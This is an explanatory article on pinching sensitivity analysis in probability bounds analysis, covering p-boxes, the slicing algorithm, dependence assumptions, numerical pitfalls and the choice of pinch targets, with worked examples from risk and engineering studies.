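# Pinching sensitivity analysis: finding which uncertain inputs most widen a risk bound

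## What a risk bound is and what pinching asks of it

Pinching is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's result depends on its inputs. Analysts use it in risk calculations where they know some inputs so poorly that the result is a range of probabilities. They replace one uncertain input with a more precise one, run the calculation again and record how much the range narrows. Then they restore that input and do the same to the next. The input whose replacement narrows the range most is the first candidate for further research.

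Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, gives an example in which the range is inconveniently wide. An inspector tests ten animals from an imported herd before letting the herd pass. If infected animals get through, an outbreak follows. Iskandar puts the infection probability between 0.0002 and 0.0032, and the cost of an outbreak between 5 million and 20 million. If the inputs are independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0 and 0.477.

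That interval, from the lowest to the highest risk consistent with the stated inputs, is a risk bound. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, give a rule for using one to judge whether a system is safe. The system is certifiably safe if the upper end of the bound is no higher than the largest tolerable failure probability, and certifiably unsafe if the lower end is above that probability. If the tolerable probability falls between the two ends, the information is insufficient to decide. For example, an inspector who will accept a 5% chance of a loss above 3 million cannot decide from a bound of 0 to 0.477.

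More information would help, but suppose the budget covers only one study, either a survey of infection in the exporting herds or an audit of what past outbreaks cost. Pinching is a way to choose between them before spending the money.

### Stating an uncertain input

Research can reduce only some of the uncertainty in a risk calculation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which study could reduce. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives the example of a levee's capacity to withstand a given water level. The levee has a definite strength, but the decision maker does not know it. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation in a quantity, such as the height of the waves that reach the levee from one storm to the next. A longer record would describe that variation better but would not reduce it.

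The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (2026) bases it on how the model is constructed, not on intrinsic properties of the physical world. Any spread that remains when the model's parameters are fixed is aleatory, while uncertainty about the parameters themselves is epistemic. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, compare the two to ice and snow, which look very different until one studies them closely. Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2007), in *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis*, concede that the distinction is philosophically difficult but keep it because it is hard to see how anyone could manage information collection efficiently without first acknowledging where information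 is missing.

An analyst who knows only the limits of a quantity states it as an interval, which allows any value and any pattern of variation within those limits. An analyst with plentiful data can state a precise distribution, which is easiest to picture as a cumulative distribution function, the curve that gives the probability that the quantity is x or less for each value x. Many inputs fall between these two cases, and the analyst can state them as probability boxes. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of lower and upper cumulative distribution functions that enclose every distribution the analyst thinks possible.

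Iskandar's infection probability is a small example. Its minimum is 0.0002, its maximum is 0.0032, and its median, which Iskandar assumed, is 0.0016. The upper curve shows the most favourable case these numbers allow, with half the probability at the minimum and half at the median, so it jumps to 0.5 at 0.0002 and to 1 at 0.0016. The lower curve shows the least favourable case, with half the probability at the median and half at the maximum, so it jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 0.0016 and to 1 at 0.0032. At any value, the box's two curves bound the chance that the infection probability is that value or less. At 0.001, for instance, the upper curve is at 0.5 and the lower at 0, so the chance is between 0 and 0.5.

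The area between the curves, called the breadth of the p-box, is 0.0015. If Iskandar had supplied only the minimum and maximum, the breadth would have been 0.0030, so the one extra fact halved it.

Intervals and precise distributions are both limiting cases of the p-box. For an interval, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the left end and the lower curve does so at the right end. For a precise distribution, the two curves coincide. Probability bounds analysis can therefore take all three kinds of input together and return bounds on the output distribution. It gives the same answer as ordinary probability theory when all the inputs are precise distributions with specified dependence, and the same answer as interval arithmetic when they are all ranges. However, a p-box defined only by its two curves includes every distribution that fits between them, even some that an expert would reject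 as far-fetched. Ferson and Tucker think this may matter little when the concern is the probability of extreme events rather than the shape of the distribution.

A Dempster-Shafer structure states the same sort of knowledge in another form, as a set of intervals that each carry a share of the total probability. For the infection probability, the structure has two members:

- the interval [0.0002, 0.0016], with a share of 0.5
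- the interval [0.0016, 0.0032], with a share of 0.5

Half of the probability lies somewhere in the first interval, but the structure does not specify where. At a value x, the upper curve of the p-box is the sum of the shares of all intervals that begin at or below x, and the lower curve is the sum of the shares of those that end at or below x. For these two intervals, the sums reproduce the box above. Unlike the bars of a histogram, the intervals in a structure may overlap.

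The output of the calculation is also a p-box, and an analyst reads the risk bound from it at one threshold. In the herd model, at a loss of 3 million, the upper curve is at 1 and the lower curve is at 0.523. Subtracting each from 1 gives a chance of a larger loss between 0 and 0.477.

### The pinch and the percent reduction

To pinch an input is to replace it, hypothetically, with a less uncertain one and see how much the output bound narrows. The replacement can be a single value, a precise distribution or just a tighter p-box. All other inputs stay as they were. Ferson and Tucker write T for the baseline, the result before any pinch, and R for the result after it. They score the pinch as

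percent reduction = 100 × (1 − unc(R) / unc(T))

where unc( ) stands for whatever measure of uncertainty the analyst has chosen. When the result is an interval, the obvious choice is its width.

Their smallest example multiplies three inputs, x, y and z. Each lies in [0, 2], and nothing else is known about them. Because no input can be negative, the product is smallest when any of them is 0 and largest when all of them are 2, so the baseline is [0, 8]. Pinching x to 1, the midpoint of its range, makes the product 1 × y × z, which lies in [0, 4]. The width falls from 8 to 4, a reduction of 100 × (1 − 4/8) = 50%.

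Pinching y or z also gives a 50% reduction, so the results here give no reason to study one input before another. The three reductions sum to 150% because they are not shares of a fixed total. Adding more such inputs does not lower the percentage. With ten, the product ranges from 0 to 1,024, and fixing any one input at 1 still halves the range.

Pinching gives a more useful answer when the inputs differ, and that answer can contradict the most familiar kind of sensitivity analysis, which takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. Aughenbaugh and Paredis give the function f = ab + a²c, where a lies in [6, 17], b is exactly 2 and c lies in [1, 2]. The output increases with both a and c, so the baseline runs from 48 (a = 6, c = 1) to 612 (a = 17, c = 2). Pinching each input to its midpoint gives these results:

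| Input | What is known | Derivative of f | f after the pinch | Percent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | [6, 17] | 14 to 70 | [155.25, 287.5] | 77% |
| b | exactly 2 | 6 to 17 | [48, 612] | 0% |
| c | [1, 2] | 36 to 289 | [66, 467.5] | 29% |

Derivatives don't account for how uncertain each input is. They make c look like the most important input, because a unit change in c moves the output further than a unit change in a over most of the range. But c can be wrong by only one unit in total, while a can be wrong by eleven. The derivative for b is well above zero, even though there is nothing left to learn about b. Aughenbaugh and Paredis conclude that a complete analysis has to consider both the behaviour of the system and the state of the information about it. The percent reduction combines the two in one number, which is its main appeal.

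### Where the method came from and what it is for

The idea behind pinching predates its use with p-boxes. In Monte Carlo simulation, analysts draw random values from each input's distribution, run the model on them, and repeat this many times to build up a distribution of results. Many of these analysts already routinely reduced one variable's distribution at a time to its mean or another fixed value, repeated the simulation, and compared the variance of the output with the baseline variance. Ferson and Tucker cite Iman (1987), Iman and Hora (1990), and Helton and colleagues (1995) as examples.

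They also knew that the fixed value is arbitrary, that the effects of pairs and larger groups of variables are hard to handle, and that when several interested parties take part in the analysis, one of them may manipulate it.

Ferson and Tucker extended the idea to p-boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures in their report for Sandia National Laboratories, and illustrated it in a journal article, *Sensitivity analysis using probability bounding* (2006). This lets an analyst pinch a p-box to a precise distribution, which removes the epistemic uncertainty about the input but keeps its real variation. Monte Carlo analysis has no equivalent because its inputs are already precise distributions.

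The report lists three reasons for doing a sensitivity analysis: to understand how robust a conclusion is, to find out how best to control a system, and to direct future research towards the inputs that would most improve the result. Pinching away epistemic uncertainty serves the third. The baseline already provides much of what the first requires, because it contains the results of all the alternative inputs that the analyst considers possible. The second concerns the effect of changing an input, rather than of learning its value. For example, a harbour engineer may be unable to alter the waves but still have good reason to measure them. Aughenbaugh and Paredis similarly distinguish sensitivity analysis for "decision robustness" from sensitivity analysis for "information prioritization".

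### Why a pinched result stays inside the baseline

The baseline bound covers every result that some admissible combination of inputs could produce. A pinch rules out some of those combinations and introduces no new ones, so the highest remaining risk cannot exceed the old highest, and the lowest cannot fall below the old lowest. Jin and Sun state this for failure probabilities. If a set of admissible input distributions A₁ lies inside another set A₂, then the upper bound for A₁ is no higher than that for A₂, and the lower bound is no lower.

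In the three-input product, fixing x at any value t between 0 and 2 gives the result [0, 4t], which stays within the baseline [0, 8]. At t = 2 the result equals the baseline, so the reduction is zero. The property therefore guarantees that a pinch will not widen the bound, but not that it will narrow it. Jin and Sun found something similar in their one-dimensional tests. Extra information about a region of inputs that was entirely safe, or entirely in the failure zone, did not change the bounds. Only the probability close to the boundary between safety and failure made a difference.

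Some information narrows a bound far more than a similar amount of other information. In a test problem from Jin and Sun with five uncertain inputs, the true failure probability is about 0.295. Knowing only the range of each input gives a bound of [0, 1], which is useless. Splitting each range into quarters and supplying the probability of each quarter gives [0.019, 0.884]. Splitting each range into halves and supplying the probability and mean for each half gives [0.132, 0.623], with the same amount of computation. Both methods add information to the ranges, so both bounds had to fall inside [0, 1], but the bound from halves is a little over half as wide as the bound from quarters.

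Iskandar's herd example can serve as a check with two inputs replaced at once. The bounds on the median expected loss were 0.308 and 2.912 million. When Iskandar replaced each p-box with a precise distribution in a conventional analysis, the median was 1.434 million, which is inside the bounds.

Enclosure also saves work. A Monte Carlo analyst who freezes a variable usually wants to freeze it at many values and average the effects, weighted by the values' probabilities. Ferson and Tucker observe that the corresponding exercise with bounds would be to try many precise distributions and take the envelope of the results, but that the baseline calculation has already produced that envelope.

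The argument depends on three conditions. First, the replacement must be consistent with the original input, so an analyst cannot pinch [0, 2] to 3. Second, the other inputs, and the assumptions about how they depend on one another, must not become looser between the two runs. Third, the analyst must compute both bounds exactly. Sampling can miss extreme combinations of input values, which makes the baseline too narrow, and a pinched run may then extend beyond it. A negative percent reduction in that case is a sign of numerical error.

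Even an exact bound can be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If the true infection probability in the exporting herds were 0.005, above Iskandar's maximum, a real survey could raise the estimated risk above the upper end of the baseline, which no admissible pinch can do.

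## Computing the baseline bound

An input's score is the percentage by which pinching it reduces the baseline uncertainty, so an error in the baseline distorts every score. Before pinching any input, the analyst has to express each one as a p-box, decide what to assume about how the inputs depend on one another, and carry the p-boxes through the model.

### Turning evidence into p-boxes

The infection probability in the herd example came with a range and a median. Other evidence gives other boxes. A range alone gives an interval. For an input with minimum a, maximum b and a known mean μ, Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives these curves:

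- lower curve = (x − μ) / (x − a) for x between μ and b, with 0 below μ and 1 from b upwards
- upper curve = (b − μ) / (b − x) for x between a and μ, with 0 below a and 1 from μ upwards

For a value x above the mean, the lower curve gives the smallest probability that can lie at or below x. This minimum is reached when a probability p sits at the minimum value a, where it lowers the mean most, and the rest sits just above x. The mean is then pa + (1 − p)x, and setting this equal to μ gives p = (x − μ)/(x − a). With any less probability at or below x, the mean would be too high. The upper curve comes from the mirror image of this argument, with the probability split between x and b.

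The cost of an outbreak in the herd example has a minimum of 5 million, a mean of 10 million and a maximum of 20 million. At 15 million the lower curve is (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5, so there is at least an even chance that the cost is 15 million or less. Knowing the mean cuts the breadth of the box from 15 million to about 9.5 million. Knowing the standard deviation too would narrow it further. If no formula is available for a combination of facts, the analyst can draw a box for each fact and overlay them, keeping the higher of the lower curves and the lower of the upper curves at every value.

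Sometimes the analyst knows the family of the distribution but not its parameters. Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, take a normal distribution with a mean between 1.5 and 2 and a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1. The box is the envelope of all the normal curves within these limits. The probability of a value of 3 or less is lowest (0.84) for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and highest (0.98) for a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. At x = 1, the upper curve comes from a standard deviation of 1 and the lower curve from 0.7, so no single distribution traces either edge. They then discard the family and keep only the two curves, though methods that keep the family can give narrower results.

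Trial counts can also define a box. For k failures in n trials, Ferson (2018), in *SIPTA Summer School*, puts the failure probability between two beta distributions, beta(k, n − k + 1) and beta(k + 1, n − k). Two failures in ten trials give distributions with means of 0.18 and 0.27. The box gives a confidence interval at any chosen level. This box is weaker evidence than a physical limit because a confidence interval sometimes misses the true value.

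Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006) argue in *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* that giving a poorly known input a uniform distribution over its range, as many analysts would, assumes too much. A uniform distribution implies a probability of exactly 0.5 that the value is in the lower half of the range, which the range alone does not imply. The result also depends on how the quantity is expressed. Ferson points out that analysts who assume a uniform distribution for a decay rate will disagree with those who assume one for the half-life, though both have the same information. A p-box comes out the same on either scale.

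Using p-boxes instead of precise distributions can change a conclusion. In the 2021 paper, Iskandar reworked a published cost-effectiveness study of computer-assisted knee replacement that had seven poorly known inputs. With precise distributions, the operation was always worth its cost at £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). With p-boxes over the same ranges, a small part of the p-box for the net benefit fell below zero. When Iskandar made the ranges ten times wider, that p-box extended to −£600,000 or lower. The original study did not report standard deviations for the precise distributions, so Iskandar had to assume them. The exercise is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

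### The slicing algorithm

Intervals are easier to carry through a model than p-boxes, so the slicing algorithm turns each p-box into a set of weighted intervals:

1. Cut the probability scale of each input, from 0 to 1, into slices. For a slice from c to d, the interval begins where the upper curve first rises above c and ends where the lower curve first reaches d. Its weight is d − c.
2. Form every combination of one slice from each input. Each combination is a cell, a small region of input values.
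3. Find the smallest and largest output the model can produce in each cell.
4. Give each cell a weight. If the inputs are independent, multiply the weights of its slices.
5. Reassemble the output p-box by adding up the weights, as for a Dempster-Shafer structure. The smallest outputs build the upper curve and the largest outputs build the lower one.

A stripped-down herd problem is small enough to do by hand. Suppose an importer buys one untested animal, and an infected animal always starts an outbreak. The expected cost is the infection probability times the cost of an outbreak. With two slices per input, the infection probability has the same two intervals as before. For the outbreak cost, the lower curve reaches 0.5 at 15 million and 1 at 20 million. The upper curve jumps straight to 0.67 at 5 million, so both cost intervals begin there. The product rises with both inputs, which puts its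 extremes at the ends of the intervals:

| Infection probability | Outbreak cost (millions) | Smallest expected cost | Largest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 to 0.0016 | 5 to 15 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.0002 to 0.0016 | 5 to 20 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0016 to 0.0032 | 5 to 15 | 8,000 | 48,000 |
| 0.0016 to 0.0032 | 5 to 20 | 8,000 | 64,000 |

Under independence, each cell has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The upper curve of the output rises to 0.5 at 1,000 and to 1 at 8,000, and the lower curve rises by 0.25 at each of 24,000, 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000. Only the last cell can produce an expected cost above 60,000, and it need not, so the probability of exceeding 60,000 is between 0 and 0.25.

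That bound is wider than the evidence justifies because the last cell treats the upper half of the cost distribution as if it could all equal 20 million. With 20 slices per input, the upper end falls to 0.20, and it approaches 0.18 as the number of slices grows. Schöbi and Sudret found the same pattern in their normal example, where coarse slicing made the output box too wide and never too narrow.

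Step 3 is usually the hard one. In the 2026 paper, Iskandar evaluated the herd model at the 16 corners of each four-input cell. Corners are enough when the output only rises or only falls with each input. For a function such as x(1 − x) on [0, 1], both corners give 0, but the maximum of 0.25 lies between them. An analyst who cannot rule out a maximum or minimum between the corners has to run an optimiser in every cell, which takes far more computation.

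The number of cells also grows quickly, and twenty inputs with five slices each make about 95 trillion. Schöbi and Sudret avoid the full grid by drawing random combinations of slices. They also replace the slow model with a fast approximation fitted to a modest number of runs. Helton and colleagues similarly ran a model of a safety system with a weak link and a strong link 200 times, fitted a response surface to the results and used the surface for a much larger sample.

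Ferson and Tucker warn that the output bound should include the error from such an approximation. They also advise against dropping inputs that seem minor to make the fit easier, since several small uncertainties can add up to a large one. They prefer to replace a complicated p-box with its range, which can widen the result but cannot hide uncertainty.

### Dependence between the inputs

The analyst's assumption about dependence changes only the weights in step 4, not the cells or their smallest and largest outputs.

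In the one-animal example, each slice has a total weight of 0.5, so the weights of the two cells that contain it must add up to 0.5. One number, t, therefore determines all four weights: the first and last cells have weight t, and the two middle cells have 0.5 − t each. The highest probability of an expected cost above 60,000 is t. If infection rate and outbreak cost are independent, t is 0.25. It is 0.5 if high infection rates always accompany costly outbreaks, and 0 if they never do.

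An analyst who knows the pattern of dependence can specify it with a copula. A copula is a function C(u, v) that gives the probability that one input is in the lowest fraction u of its distribution while the other is in the lowest fraction v of its own. It describes how the inputs move together separately from how each one varies. The weight of a cell with slices from c₁ to d₁ and from c₂ to d₂ is

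C(d₁, d₂) − C(c₁, d₂) − C(d₁, c₂) + C(c₁, c₂)

For independence, C(u, v) = uv, and the formula reduces to multiplying the two weights. A Gaussian copula has the same dependence structure as two correlated normal variables. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives C(0.5, 0.5) = 1/3, so t rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

Often nobody knows the pattern. Fréchet bounds hold whatever the dependence between the inputs, and Iskandar computes them by treating the cell weights as unknowns. For a threshold y, the highest probability of exceeding y is the largest possible total weight of the cells whose largest output is above y. The lowest probability is the smallest possible total weight of the cells whose smallest output is above y. The weights must satisfy two conditions:

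- no weight is negative
- for each slice of each input, the weights of all the cells that contain it add up to the weight of that slice

Both the totals and the conditions are linear in the weights, so these are linear programs, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. Each threshold needs its own pair of programs, and the worst pattern of dependence at one threshold may be harmless at another.

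In the one-animal example, the program only has to choose t, and the bound for 60,000 becomes 0 to 0.5. The second condition prevents an overestimate in the bound for 40,000. Two cells can exceed 40,000, and each could weigh as much as 0.5 on its own, so adding their maximum weights would give a probability of 1. But both cells contain the upper slice of the infection probability, whose total weight is 0.5, so the correct upper end is 0.5. Ferson shows that the same mistake makes the p-box too wide in a nine-cell example.

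Iskandar ran the full herd model under eleven sets of assumptions. The model has two pairs of inputs. One pair is the infection probability and the outbreak cost. The other is the test's sensitivity and specificity, its chances of being right about infected and about healthy animals. These four sets cover most of the spread in the results:

| Assumption about dependence | Highest median of expected loss (millions) | Highest probability of a loss above 3 million |
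|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula within each pair | 2.884 | 0.463 |
| Everything independent | 2.912 | 0.477 |
| Unknown between infection probability and outbreak cost | 3.024 | 0.502 |
| Unknown between the two pairs | 3.080 | 0.525 |

The lowest median was 0.308 million and the lowest probability was 0 in all eleven. Dependence moved only the pessimistic side, and not very far. Other models are much more sensitive to dependence. Ferson calculates the risk of an uncontrolled fire by multiplying four uncertain probabilities: an ignition source, abundant fuel, late detection and suppression system failure. Under independence the mean risk is at most 0.0012. With no assumption about dependence it could be 0.04, more than thirty times as high.

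Analysts often try a few correlation coefficients between −1 and +1 instead of computing Fréchet bounds. This understates the uncertainty because many patterns of dependence share the same correlation, and some of them lead to outputs that none of these trials would produce.

Even when inputs are independent, multiplying slice weights gives a valid bound but not always the tightest one, because it allows the position of one input within its interval to depend on the other. Ferson's example multiplies X, which lies in [−1, 1], by Y, which has half its probability in [−1, 0] and half in [0, 1]. Slicing gives only the interval [−1, 1] for the product, so a mean of 1 looks possible. If X and Y are fully independent, however, the mean of the product is the product of the means, which cannot exceed 0.5.

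### Errors that distort a comparison

A baseline that is slightly too wide may be harmless if it is used only to decide whether the risk is tolerable. But pinching compares the bound's width before and after an input is pinched, and an error that affects the two widths unequally can change the ranking of the inputs.

Repeated variables are a good example. When software evaluates a formula one operation at a time, it forgets that two appearances of the same variable must take the same value. Ferson and Tucker's illustration is A − A, which comes out as an interval around zero when it should be exactly zero. Consider the share A/(A + B), with A and B both in [1, 2]. The true range is from 1/3 to 2/3. Evaluated one operation at a time, it is [1, 2] divided by [2, 4], or 0.25 to 1. Pinching each input to 1.5 then gives:

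| Pinched input | True percent reduction | Percent reduction one operation at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 77% |
| B | 49% | 31% |

The two inputs are equally important, but the faulty calculation ranks A far above B. Fixing A at one number removes both its uncertainty and the extra width caused by repeating it in the formula, and the calculation counts both reductions as A's effect. Rewriting the share as 1/(1 + B/A), in which each variable appears once, gives the two inputs equal rank. Minimising and maximising the whole formula over each cell, as step 3 requires, also does this.

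Sampling causes the opposite error. If the model is a black box, which an analyst can run but not inspect, the simplest way to estimate its extremes is to try many random inputs and keep the smallest and largest outputs. Ferson and Tucker note that the resulting range is not guaranteed to enclose the true one. It can miss a large part of it. In the earlier product of ten inputs in [0, 2], which can reach 1,024, a million uniform random draws have less than a 1% chance of producing any value above 512. Pinching one input to 1 leaves nine to sample, and each draw is then more than ten times as likely to exceed half of the new maximum. The baseline therefore misses more of its range than the pinched run does, which makes the pinch look less useful than it is.

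Outward-directed rounding keeps a bound valid by rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, which widens it. The added width is negligible at full machine precision but may not be at the precision of a printed table. For example, rounding a risk between 0.0004 and 0.0012 outward to three decimals gives 0 to 0.002, which is two and a half times as wide.

These errors are why the baseline and every pinch need the same settings. In the one-animal example, moving from two slices to 20 narrows the bound from 0.25 to 0.20. An analyst who made that change after running the baseline would record a 20% reduction even if the pinch had no effect. Changing the dependence assumption causes a similar problem. With the test's accuracy modelled by a Gaussian copula, Iskandar's upper probability is 0.475 if the two pairs are independent and 0.525 if their dependence is unknown. Assuming unknown dependence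 in the baseline and independence in the pinch would add a spurious 9.5% to the reduction, unless the analyst meant to pinch dependence.

Iskandar's results contain some numerical noise. Leaving the dependence between sensitivity and specificity unknown gives an upper probability of 0.475, below the 0.477 for full independence. The exact upper bound could not be lower with unknown dependence, because independence is one of the possibilities it includes. The reported medians are also all multiples of 28,000, which suggests that Iskandar read them from a grid with that spacing. A pinch that moved a median by less than one step might not change the reported value.

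The settings to hold fixed across both runs include the slices, the optimiser and its tolerance, the grid of thresholds, the form of the formula and any random draws. An easy check is to replace an input with an identical copy of itself. The reduction should be zero, and any other value measures the noise. Doubling the number of slices in both runs shows whether the reduction has settled. Neither check guarantees an accurate reduction, because when both widths are slightly too large, their ratio can be too high or too low. Ferson and Tucker list guaranteed bounds on the reduction itself as a problem for future research.

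### Software

For formulas that an analyst can write out, Ferson teaches with pba.r, an R library. The command `minmaxmean(5, 20, 10)` builds the box for the outbreak cost, and separate operators combine boxes under independence, perfect dependence, opposite dependence or no assumption about dependence. An ordinary plus sign treats separately built inputs as independent, so an analyst who wants Fréchet bounds has to use the operator that makes no assumption. Ferson also notes that the library's box for a known range, mean and standard deviation is valid but not as tight as it could be.

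Models that exist only as computer programs need slicing with an optimiser. Iskandar published R code for this with the 2021 paper, under an open licence. UncertaintyQuantification.jl, an open-source Julia package, handles intervals, p-boxes and copulas, and can call external engineering solvers. It can compute a failure probability with a double-loop method, which searches over the interval parameters and keeps the distribution family, or with random slicing, which uses only the bounding curves and can return a wider interval. Either method can supply the baseline, as long as the pinched runs use the same method.

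## Choosing what to pinch an input to

Once the baseline is ready, the analyst must choose a replacement for each uncertain input. The replacement is a guess about what research might reveal, because pinching is done before that research. Different guesses can give the same input very different scores.

Ferson and Tucker describe four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it imitates |
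|---|---|---|
| A single value | Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty | Measuring a constant exactly, or holding a varying quantity perfectly steady |
| A precise distribution | Epistemic uncertainty | A complete study of a varying quantity |
| An interval with no variation | Aleatory uncertainty | Discovering that a quantity is constant |
| A smaller p-box | Some of the uncertainty | A realistic study |

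### What each replacement stands for

Pinching an input to a single value makes sense if the input has one true value, such as a levee's strength. For a quantity that varies, such as wave height, a single value doesn't represent what research could achieve, although it does represent what a perfect breakwater would achieve. Ferson and Tucker think such pinches are useful for planning remediation or designing a manufacturing process, where engineers can regulate a quantity. They are risky for ranking research projects, because part of the score can come from variation that research wouldn't remove.

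Oberguggenberger, King and Schmelzer (2007), in *Imprecise probability methods for sensitivity analysis in engineering*, give an example of point pinches. For a project on the Ariane 5 rocket, they used a simplified model of part of a launcher, and each run took an hour. The output measured how far the loads could grow before the structure failed. They let three inputs vary, a temperature and two booster loads, then set the spread of each to zero in turn. Fixing the larger booster load narrowed the output p-box most, and fixing the smaller one had little effect.

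Pinching an input to a precise distribution represents a study that determines the distribution exactly. No finite record of waves can do this, so the pinch is optimistic. It still gives a useful limit, because a real study that ends with a p-box containing the true distribution cannot narrow the bound more than a pinch to that distribution would.

A less familiar pinch removes the variation in an input but keeps the ignorance about its value. It applies when an analyst has allowed for variation in a quantity that may turn out to be constant. For example, Iskandar's p-box for the infection probability assumes a median of 0.0016. A constant is its own median, so if the infection probability is constant, it must equal 0.0016. With a less precise median, the pinch would leave an interval of possible constants.

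This pinch is possible only if a constant fits inside the p-box. The upper curve must reach 1 at or before the value where the lower curve rises above 0. A normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1 fails this test even if its mean is uncertain, because the quantity has to vary. An engineer could still hold such a quantity at a fixed value, but nobody could discover that it had always been constant.

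Most real studies end with a smaller p-box. NASA carried out this kind of pinch in a contest that Crespo, Kenny and Giesy describe in *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*. The model represented a remotely piloted twin-jet aircraft and had 17 inputs whose uncertainty could be reduced. Each team ranked the inputs by how much a tighter description of each might narrow the results, including the range of failure probabilities, and chose four. NASA then sent the team tighter descriptions of those four. Teams could ask only once, which imitated a limited budget. A description counted as an improvement only if it lay within the original one.

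The size of the p-box that replaces an input can change how the inputs rank. In the earlier function f = ab + a²c, pinching a to its midpoint reduces the width of the result by 77%, and pinching c to its midpoint reduces it by 29%. But suppose c is easy to measure exactly, while the best feasible study of a would narrow its range by only a quarter, from [6, 17] to [7.375, 15.625]. Narrowing a would reduce the width of the result by only 20%, so c would be the better choice. An analyst who knows roughly how much a study could narrow each input should pinch the input by that amount.

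### Eight pinches of a simple sum

Ferson and Tucker tried out these replacements on the sum of two inputs, A + B. In seven of their eight studies, the inputs are:

- A, a uniform distribution with a minimum between 4 and 5 and a maximum between 5 and 6
- B, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean between 8 and 9, cut off at 5.4 and 11.6

The breadth of the sum is 2.12 if A and B are independent and 3.05 if their dependence is unknown. The eighth study uses different inputs. A has a minimum of 4, a maximum of 7 and a mean between 5 and 6. B has a triangular distribution with a minimum between 7 and 9, a peak between 8 and 10, and a maximum between 9 and 12.

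They also estimated the range of reductions for each study, which runs from the smallest to the largest percent reduction over all admissible pinches of one input, limited here to the kind of pinch in question.

| Study | Dependence at baseline | Pinch | Percent reduction | Range of reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | A to uniform from 4.5 to 5.5 | 47.1% | 46.2% to 50.4% |
| 2 | Independent | B to normal with mean 8.5 | 47.2% | No variation |
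| 3 | Unknown | A to uniform from 4.5 to 5.5 | 32.8% | 0% to 65.6% |
| 4 | Unknown | B to normal with mean 8.5 | 32.8% | No variation |
| 5 | Unknown | Dependence to independence | 30.5% | 30.4% to 32.5% |
| 6 | Independent | A to a point | 50.4% | No variation |
| 7 | Independent | B to a point | 52.4% | No variation |
| 8 | Independent | A to an interval with no variation | 32.3% | No variation |

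Pinching A or B to a distribution or a point, with independent inputs, gives four reductions in breadth between 47.1% and 52.4%. The differences come from slicing, and all four reductions should be exactly 50%. The breadth of a p-box equals the difference between the means of its two curves, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A and B each have a breadth of 1, so the exact baseline breadth is 2, and pinching either input to any admissible distribution or point leaves exactly 1. The difference between 52.4% for B and 50.4% for A is therefore numerical error and does not justify ranking B above A.

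When the dependence between A and B is unknown, pinching an input to a point reduces the breadth much more than pinching it to a distribution. Pinching A or B to a distribution reduces the breadth by 32.8%, but Ferson and Tucker report that pinching A to a point would reduce it by 65.5%, and B by 66.9%. The extra reduction comes from removing the uncertainty about dependence, which has no effect once one input is constant.

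In the eighth study, A has a mean between 5 and 6 and can take values from 4 to 7. Removing its variation narrows A to the interval [5, 6], because a constant equals its own mean. This reduces the breadth of A from 2.62 to 1, even though the analyst has learned nothing more about the value of the mean.

### Pinching the dependence

The fifth study treats the lack of knowledge about dependence as another uncertain input. Replacing "unknown" with "independent" reduces the breadth from 3.05 to 2.12, or by 30.5%, which is almost as much as a complete study of A or B would achieve in the same setting. To learn about dependence, researchers might work out the mechanism that links two quantities, or record both together many times.

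Measuring the correlation between two inputs is usually not enough to determine how they depend on each other. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example that adds two whole numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Learning that their correlation is exactly zero removes little of the uncertainty about the sum. An analyst who plans to measure a correlation should therefore not estimate the study's value by pinching the inputs to independence.

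Knowing the direction of the dependence can help more. In another example, Ferson and colleagues assume that two inputs are at least as likely to be low together as they would be if they were independent. This narrows the bounds noticeably, but least in the tails. They also note that dependence usually makes no difference to a sum or product if one of the inputs is an interval. Pinching the dependence would then score zero, so there would be no reason to study the dependence.

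A strong assumed dependence can also change the scores of the inputs themselves. Oberguggenberger and colleagues repeated their launcher analysis with fuzzy sets, which describe an input by nested ranges of increasing plausibility. They first assumed that the inputs were unrelated, then that the two booster loads were almost perfectly linked. Their measure of output uncertainty gives these reductions:

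| Input fixed at its central value | Inputs unrelated | Booster loads linked |
|---|---|---|
| Larger booster load | 73% | 79% |
| Smaller booster load | 3% | 76% |
| Temperature | 14% | 25% |

The smaller load moves from last place to a close second because fixing it now almost fixes the larger load too. If the link is real, a cheap measurement of one load would also reveal the other. But if the analyst assumed the link for convenience, the 76% results from that assumption and does not justify measuring the smaller load.

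### How much the target can matter

The third study shows the largest effect of choosing a different target. Every pinch in it replaces A with a precise distribution that the original p-box allows, but the percent reduction ranges from 0% to 65.6%:

| A pinched to | Breadth of A + B | Percent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 4 to 6 | 3.05 | 0% |
| Uniform from 4.5 to 5.5 | 2.05 | 32.8% |
| Exactly 5 | 1.05 | 65.6% |

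The breadth after the pinch is about 1.05 plus the distance between the minimum and maximum of A. The rest of A's distribution has no effect.

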